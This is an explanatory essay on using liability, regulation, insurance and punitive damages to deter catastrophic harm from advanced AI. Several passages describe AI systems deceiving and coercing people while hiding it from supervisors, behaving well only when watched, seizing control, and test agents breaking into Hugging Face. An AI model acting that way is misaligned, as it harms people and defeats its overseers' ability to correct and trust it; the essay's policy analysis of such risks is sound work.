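Regulators' limited knowledge is mostly a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator that can't tell a dangerous system from a harmless one has to set the same standard for both, which will be too lax for the dangerous system and too strict for the harmless one. Weil goes further, arguing that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could make the most advanced AI safe.

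But developers may also misjudge the danger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. If the companies underestimate the risk, liability leads them to take even less care than their limited assets alone would explain. A company may also know about a danger and hide it. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA's training group did, and concealed some of it.

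Regulation has an advantage over punishment after the fact when the possible harm exceeds a developer's assets. A rule requiring companies to test their systems before release applies equally to a start-up and a company worth $1 trillion. The regulator still has to threaten a penalty for breaking the rule, but the penalty only needs to exceed what the company would save by skipping the test, divided by the chance of getting caught. A company may easily be able to pay that penalty even if it could never pay for a catastrophe.

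A developer's chance of being sued depends on the kind of harm. If a known AI system shut down a city's power grid, there would be plenty of plaintiffs. Weil thinks nobody could sue over AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere in elections. He also thinks it would be implausible to sue a developer for publishing a powerful model that pushed its competitors into releasing something unsafe. Volkswagen's exhaust raised a similar difficulty, because nobody could identify the people it had killed.

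Escaping a lawsuit is a different problem from being unable to pay damages, though Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that economists have used the terms for the two interchangeably. The difference matters because courts can correct for the first problem by raising damages. If victims could trace a $10 billion harm to the developer only half the time, damages of $20 billion would restore its incentive to be careful. But doubling the damages would not make a developer more careful if it already owed twenty times what it has.

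For ordinary products, liability costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. For the most advanced AI, inspection could easily be the more economical choice. An inspection system that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $20 trillion harm by 0.005 percentage points.

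In the 1983 model, it is often best to use both liability and regulation, because liability pushes companies that pose unusual risks to do more than the rules require. However, liability adds nothing in that model if a company's assets are small enough compared with the harm. Regulation also has a gap, which Shavell describes in the 1986 paper. A company that obeys the rules does not pay for the remaining risk, so too many companies may enter a dangerous business. To prevent that, a regulator would need the power to refuse permission altogether.

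### Payable, bankrupting and court-destroying harms

In Shavell's 1983 model, a company's expected liability is

chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

The threat of a lawsuit weakens in different ways as the possible harm grows.

BP could pay for the harm its spill caused, since the company survived and is still paying. A company that can pay for a harm has the same interest in preventing it as the victims do, as long as the victims can sue and the company's managers see the risk.

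A harm is bankrupting when the damages exceed the company's assets. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, much less than Chicago juries awarded for Boeing's passengers, damages would reach $10 trillion. The developer still has some financial reason to prevent such a harm, because it could lose all its assets. But as Weil points out, once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm gets. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce a $20 trillion catastrophe to a $2 trillion one. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, the system is worth $18 billion a year to society but nothing to a developer with $1 trillion, which would go bankrupt either way.

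If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, nobody could collect damages. Weil observes that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still disrupt society so badly that the legal system stopped working. Carlsmith's scenario of a permanent loss of control could also make lawsuits impossible, even if most people survived. In these cases the chance of a successful lawsuit is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, whatever damages the law provides for. In Becker's model, too, no penalty deters anyone if the chance of conviction is zero.

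The table shows what a 0.1-point cut in the yearly risk would be worth in each case. The company has $1 trillion in assets and faces strict liability, and victims of the first two harms always sue.

| Kind of harm | Example | Value to society | Saving in the company's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payable | A $65 billion disaster, like BP's | $65 million | $65 million |
| Bankrupting | A $20 trillion disaster | $20 billion | $1 billion |
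| Court-destroying | Human extinction, or permanent loss of control to AI | Far more than $20 billion | Nothing |

The boundaries depend on the company as well as the harm, because a disaster that BP could pay for would have bankrupted most other companies. There is also no sharp line between harms that would bankrupt a company and harms that would destroy the courts. If courts had a 50% chance of surviving a catastrophe, the developer's expected legal penalty would be half what it would be if they were certain to survive. Past a certain point, the expected penalty therefore falls as the catastrophe gets worse.

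### No second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, as they usually handle new dangers, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the mistake. He used the term "existential risk" for a danger that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He also warned against relying on institutions that had developed through experience with other kinds of risk.

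Liability law is one of those institutions. Companies take its threats seriously partly because they have seen courts carry them out, but no developer will see a competitor punished for human extinction. Even at the paper mills, the effect of seeing a neighbour fined faded after about a year. The clearest improvements after the three disasters also depended on people surviving to learn what had gone wrong.

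Bostrom's argument is also a problem for regulators, who would have to write rules against a disaster nobody has seen. But the argument concerns only the final disaster. If dangerous AI systems tend to cause smaller accidents first, developers, courts and regulators will have some chance to learn from them. They may still fail to, as BP did after its near miss in the North Sea.

### Whether developers would protect themselves

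Carlsmith points out that the people who build a dangerous AI system have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of punishment, because they could die along with everyone else. This reason matters most for harms that would destroy the courts, since no court would be left to punish anyone.

Self-preservation gives developers some incentive to take precautions, but only in proportion to their own share of the loss. Suppose ten executives run a company, and each would give up $10 million to cut their own yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Together they would pay up to $100 million for a precaution that did this. If it cut the risk equally for all eight billion people on Earth, it would be worth $8 trillion, even with each life valued at just $1 million.

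The executives might be more generous than this, because they would be spending shareholders' money to save their own lives. Most of them also care about their families and strangers. But an executive who believes that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous system may think that holding back would give up the profit and hardly reduce the danger to anyone. Some developers may also hope that advanced AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, which gives them a personal reason to hurry.

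People also have to recognise a danger before they can protect themselves from it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had strong reasons to avoid a blowout, but they had been slow to react to earlier trouble in the same well.

Knowing about a danger to themselves may not be enough to make people stop. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their companies still kept developing more capable systems. That doesn't prove they are reckless, since they may have spent more on safety because of the risk, or believed that less careful companies would otherwise take the lead.

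### The threat of prison

Becker recognised that fines alone cannot deter people whose offences do more harm than they can pay for, and said courts should add prison or other punishments in such cases. Shavell's remedies for this "judgment-proof problem" likewise include criminal liability, which can send a manager to prison even when the company is already bankrupt.

No chief executive served a prison sentence in any of the three cases, so top managers have had little to fear. Prosecutors would probably try harder after a million deaths, but they would still have to prove that particular people had committed a crime.

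Even certain punishment would be a weak threat against a rare accident. Suppose an executive expects a $5 million bonus for releasing an AI system early, and would pay $100 million to avoid a long prison sentence. The early release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the executive expects a 5% chance of conviction if one happens. Then:

expected cost of prison = $100 million × 0.1% × 5% = $5,000

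Even a 100% chance of conviction would raise this only to $100,000, still far below the bonus. A longer sentence could not make up the difference, because nobody can serve more than a lifetime in prison. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts, nobody would go to prison.

The threat would be much stronger if the crime were skipping a required safety test. If half of the executives who did this went to prison, the expected cost to each would be $50 million, whether or not an accident followed. Becker's theory applies to any offence, so it can support punishing people for taking a forbidden risk as well as for the resulting harm. But the government would first have to decide which risks to forbid, which requires the knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

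### Investors and insurers

Investors might make a company careful before any disaster by paying less for its shares when they think it is taking large risks. But the most they can lose is the value of those shares. A precaution that removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion company becoming worthless is worth $1 billion a year to shareholders, the same as in the liability example. Even investors who priced the risk perfectly would therefore want the company to skip the same precautions.

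Pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies could lose more than their stake in an AI developer, because a $20 trillion disaster would also hurt their other investments. This gives them a reason to press the developer to be more careful than its shareholders would otherwise want. But each fund would bear only a small part of the total loss, and if the disaster destroyed the courts, no investor could collect a profit from having predicted it.

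BP's share price shows how weak this kind of warning can be. Its shares fell by about a third after the explosion, so investors had not expected the spill. Even if they had seen a 1% chance of it, the shares would have been only about a third of 1% cheaper beforehand, a difference BP's board would hardly have noticed.

Insurers could put a clearer price on the risk, but a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has little reason to buy full insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. Insuring against a 0.1% yearly chance of a $20 trillion harm would cost the AI developer at least $20 billion a year, of which $19 billion would pay for harm beyond what its assets could cover. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average result buys no insurance.

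The government could make insurance compulsory, as it does for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, but weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't. His 1986 paper gives the example of an electricity company that has $200 million of its own and must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it may cut back on inspections or training if that won't affect its premium or its cover. An insurer of advanced AI would also need reliable ways to measure how dangerous a system is, and Weil says these will probably require further scientific progress. Insurers also have limited assets, and none could pay out $20 trillion.

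### Precautions that also prevent smaller harms

A developer might prevent a catastrophe without being paid to, because the same precautions protect it from smaller accidents it would have to pay for. Suppose the precaution in the first example also cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by 10 percentage points. That saves the developer another $5 billion a year on average, so it would pay up to $6 billion for a precaution worth $25 billion to society. If the precaution prevented enough smaller accidents, even a developer that ignored the catastrophe would choose it.

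This reply works even for harms that would destroy the courts, because the developer is responding to lawsuits over smaller accidents that the courts would survive. How well it works depends on how much the precautions against small accidents also protect against large ones. Keeping thieves from copying a model, or making sure that operators can shut it down, could plausibly prevent both. But other precautions may overlap less, as at BP, where a falling injury rate was a poor guide to the danger of an explosion.

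Advanced AI may widen the gap between the two kinds of safety. Carlsmith and Weil both describe systems that behave well until they get the chance to do something much worse. A developer that paid for every small failure would have good reason to train its system until the failures stopped. But the training might only teach the system to behave well when a failure would be noticed, and the developer could not tell the difference from its falling legal bills.

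## Proposals to make AI developers pay before a catastrophe

If a catastrophe bankrupts an AI developer or destroys the courts, nobody can collect full damages afterwards. Gabriel Weil proposes to collect them earlier. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, he wants courts to charge the developer for the larger risk as well as for the actual damage. He calls this "pulling forward" the liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. (Tort law covers lawsuits over harm that does not come from a broken contract.)

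The proposal combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

American law already applies strict liability to a few activities classed as abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of advanced AI the same way.

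Under the ordinary negligence rule, a victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and Weil doubts that known precautions are enough. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he adds that courts consider a narrow question in negligence cases. After a car hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have built its system at all.

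The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders but doesn't reward them for the benefits they provide. For example, a model that finds flaws in software might help a few attackers and many more defenders. He would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence. Weil would use subsidies to reward benefits to outsiders and still make developers pay for the harm.

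Ramakrishnan also sees an advantage in negligence trials because they expose a company's misconduct and hurt its reputation. He quotes a claim that harm to reputation deters companies more than paying damages does. But one of the studies behind that claim is about corporate fraud, which seems to hurt a company's reputation much more than harming outsiders does.

Under Weil's insurance requirement, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the required cover accordingly. The developer could release the system only if it could find an insurer and afford the policy, or if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. An insurer would probably be more cautious than an optimistic developer, and the developer would have to pay the premium before any accident.

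Weil says existing insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, which would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. In his paper, he assumed that insurers might cover as much as $1 trillion, but he would start with a low limit and raise it for developers who could show they had more cover. Ordinary damages would deal with harms below the limit, and punitive damages would charge developers for the risk of larger harms.

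### Charging for the harm that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Weil supposes the court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm was therefore $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, this would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

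*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss.
- CT is the total expected loss in all the cases small enough to compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
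- EA is the average elasticity across all the cases.

Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. The expected harm, N, is $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer can expect ten near misses, each with one plaintiff who loses $10 million, and that all ten are equally related to the catastrophe. Then:

punitive damages in each case = $1 billion × 1/10 × 1 = $100 million

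The developer would pay $1.1 billion in all, of which $100 million would be ordinary compensation.

If the system deceived its supervisors in five of the cases, with an elasticity of 1, and made simple mistakes in the other five, with an elasticity of 0.2, the average elasticity would be 0.6. Each deception case would carry about $167 million in punitive damages, and each simple mistake about $33 million. The total would still be $1 billion, but most of it would be for the deception cases, which have more in common with the catastrophe.

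The formula is meant to make developers care more about catastrophic risk than about ordinary losses. A precaution that halved only the ordinary losses would save this developer $50 million. One that halved only the catastrophic risk would save $500 million, as long as the jury recognised that the risk had fallen.

The size of the award depends heavily on whether CT is the expected harm, as defined, or the harm that occurred. Suppose the developer faces only a 10% chance of a single near miss, with a loss of $10 million. CT is then $1 million, and the formula gives punitive damages of $10 billion. A 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs $1 billion on average, which is what Weil wants. But in the same post he suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done. That would raise CT to $10 million, reducing the award to $1 billion and the developer's expected payment to $100 million, a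 tenth of the harm it risked. The award in his clinical trial example is also too small unless the lawsuit was certain to happen.

Dividing by a small chance can also make the award too large to collect. If the chance of a near miss were 0.1%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that the award for a near miss would also be too large to collect if a system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. His scheme therefore works best when a catastrophe is unlikely but a near miss is not.

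### If near misses never come, or never come to light

A dangerous system might do no visible harm until it could do a great deal, so nobody would have a reason to sue in time. Weil replies that developers only need to expect near misses. If they prevent every one by making their systems safer, the law has worked without anyone paying. He also thinks many systems would show that they were dangerous early on. Some might pursue a narrow goal even if they would be caught afterwards, and others might try to seize control before they were able to.

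He admits that his proposal fails if developers and insurers can be confident that no near miss will happen. They might then take far too much risk, and governments would need other policies. Carlsmith warns that dangerous systems could behave well in every test, which would make this weakness serious.

Weil also recognises that developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. The formula offers some protection against this. Suppose a filter prevents nine of the ten expected near misses in the first example but does nothing about the catastrophe. CT falls by nine-tenths, so a court would award the full $1 billion in the one remaining case, and the developer saves only some ordinary compensation. But a court that didn't know about the filter would still assume ten cases and award only $100 million. If the filter prevented all ten, the developer would pay nothing.

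Ramakrishnan is more worried that liability will discourage developers from looking for dangers at all, since a plaintiff could use whatever they found. Society depends on these companies to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to discover and disclose an incident, or that hadn't hired independent investigators. Legislatures could also make the directors of such a company personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these measures would fully remove the incentive not to look.

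He also warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. The punitive damages Weil proposes could make this more common, since a fairly small accident could lead to a judgment large enough to threaten the company.

### Asking a jury how likely a catastrophe was

Weil suggests that specialists could estimate N by testing the system for particular ways it might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances were 1% and 0.1%, and the harm would be $100 trillion:

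expected harm = 1% × 0.1% × $100 trillion = $1 billion

Adding up the results would give a minimum estimate, since the specialists would miss some possibilities. The jury would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system, and could not treat the risk as zero just because the catastrophe hadn't happened.

Nobody can check such an estimate against experience. If one expert put the chance of the $100 trillion loss at one in a million and another at one in 1,000, N would be $100 million by the first estimate and $100 billion by the second. Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, but nobody can tell whether they do without knowing the true risk.

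His better reply is that regulators face the same difficulty. They also have to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost before the system has failed and they can learn from the failure. The difficulty is smaller for a rule that only requires companies to report accidents, because regulators can write it without estimating what a catastrophe would cost.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula. Punitive damages would rise with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that the checklist seemed arbitrary and that many of its items could not be answered yes or no. He would accept a formula fixed by law if someone could devise a good one.

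### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and an AI developer may have shown neither. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the size of these awards. In 2003 it said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable.

In Weil's clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. If they were limited to nine times the compensation, each victim would receive $900,000 in punitive damages and the developer would pay $90 million in all, less than 5% of the intended $2 billion. But the limit is not absolute. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the plaintiff's actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did.

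Weil calls these barriers formidable. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they cannot lift the constitutional limit. He thinks a statute might still help, because the limit is partly meant to give companies fair warning of what they may have to pay. He doesn't expect judges to make the change themselves. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued decades ago that courts should raise punitive damages when wrongdoers often escape lawsuits, and Weil points out that courts did not follow their advice.

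### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have so far been wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI, so the figure doesn't show what insurers would offer a developer. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI describes several start-ups that are trying to price AI risk and sell insurance against it.

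If no insurer would cover a system, Weil's requirement would stop the developer from releasing it unless the developer could cover the risk itself. That would be good if insurers had judged the system too dangerous, but they might also refuse because they could not tell how dangerous it was.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) predicts that insurers will do little to make AI safer, because they did little to make computer systems safer. Most companies did not have to report cyberattacks, so insurers had poor data. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. They assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and usually set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a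 customer that improved its security might not pay any less.

Some insurers even made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came up in a lawsuit.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive about insurers. It credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Both accounts may be right, because an insurer can demand a simple precaution without being able to measure a customer's overall risk. But there may be no equally simple precaution for the most advanced AI.

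### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because insurers had to cover rare but potentially enormous accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and limits what they owe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the limit is the most insurance available to the industry. Each reactor site now has $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors must contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor. The total is around $16 billion, a quarter of what the Gulf spill cost BP.

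*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of compensation for nuclear accidents in Europe under the Paris Convention, totaling only €1.5 billion: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Only developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would require insurance and cap the liability, but at far more than a developer could pay by itself. Trout argues that without a cap the premiums would be unaffordable. He assumes that raising the cap much above $200 billion would mostly reduce AI development rather than make it more careful.

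Trout thinks nuclear insurers avoided many of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. American nuclear insurers pooled their money to provide liability cover, so none had to worry about losing customers to a competitor over strict inspections. They sent specialist engineers to inspect the plants and based their premiums on models of how accidents could happen, since there were too few accidents for useful statistics.

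The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Once, when a company's managers had ignored warnings, the institute sent those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Operators had reason to support the institute because they would share the bill for another company's accident and the public might turn against all of them.

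Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from large accidents that injure people other than the customer. For ordinary faulty products, customers already give companies a reason to be careful. He recommends one specialist insurer for catastrophic AI risks, preferably owned by the developers, and would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks but says it did not fund the research.

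Weil rejects the nuclear model because its liability cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this may be acceptable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but he wants AI developers to bear as much of the extreme risk as possible.

However, removing the cap on liability would not guarantee that a developer could pay. Japanese law set no limit on what the operator of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 accident, but the company could not cover the cost, and the government had to take control of it. Capped liability backed by insurance may bring in more money than unlimited liability without insurance.

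### Tort law beside rules that act first

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits can fill gaps until there is proper regulation, and support it afterwards. Tort law applies to AI developers without a new statute. It can encourage them to do more than the rules require, and a company may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. But the three would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

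One of their reasons is that victims may not know whom to sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Courts are also slow, and most cases settle before a judge can clarify the law. The companies that most underestimate the danger are also the most likely to press ahead, and the threat of a lawsuit will not restrain a company that doesn't expect to do harm.

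Weil answers that a statute could settle the rules in advance, and that an insurer would correct an overconfident developer. He concedes that lawsuits cannot deal with some problems, such as developers moving to countries with weaker laws or foreign governments stealing a model. He still wants liability to be the main approach, because officials may require the wrong precautions.

Some rules don't require officials to know which precautions work. In his later article, Ramakrishnan proposes a law that would require developers to investigate and reduce their own risks, and would let independent experts or officials check that they do. The table compares this proposal with the other main options.

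| Measure | When it acts | What somebody has to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | After limited harm | How likely and how large the catastrophe was | Nobody pays if there is no near miss |
| Compulsory insurance | Before release | How much harm the system could do | Insurers may refuse or set the wrong price |
| Licensing | Before training or release | Whether the system is safe enough | Officials may approve a dangerous system or block a safe one |
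| Independent audits | During development and use | Whether the developer is looking for dangers and dealing with them | An audit may change nothing if nobody has to act on it |
| Power to halt a system | When danger appears | Whether the danger justifies stopping | Officials may wait too long |

Weil would combine two of these by having the regulator set the amount of insurance instead of granting or refusing a licence. This makes the regulator's decision easier but leaves the final decision to an insurer. The insurer would have no financial reason to refuse cover for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, whereas a regulator could refuse a licence because of that danger.

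Regulators can hurt a company by halting its system, without anyone putting a price on the harm, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX. But the FAA did not ground the plane after the first crash. A halt would also come too late if a developer had already published its AI model for anyone to copy.

### Fines in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from liability. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have made developers liable for some of the harm their systems caused, and in 2025 signed S.B. 53, which focuses on transparency. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which according to Tech Policy Press was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

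The EU's AI Act sets the largest fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 2% of BP's $65 billion total. To face a fine as large as BP's total, a company would need a turnover of about $2.2 trillion, which no company has.

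In the United States, most rules for AI developers come from states such as California, New York and Illinois. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. BP paid 65,000 times that maximum penalty. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

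The comparison with BP's total is somewhat unfair, because most of that money went to compensation and clean-up, and the AI statutes don't prevent victims from suing for damages. BP's fines alone came to about $7.3 billion, which is still about five times the largest European fine in the example and 7,300 times California's maximum.

Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless think California was right to start with reporting. Insurers and regulators need a record of accidents before they can measure the risks, and they would know much more about cyberattacks today if companies had been required to report them twenty years ago.

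A near miss in July 2026 shows how little the law now requires of AI developers. Agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack computer systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's main responses were voluntary. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other developers, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its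 role in the attack. As of 7 October, no regulator or court was reported to have penalised OpenAI for the attack.
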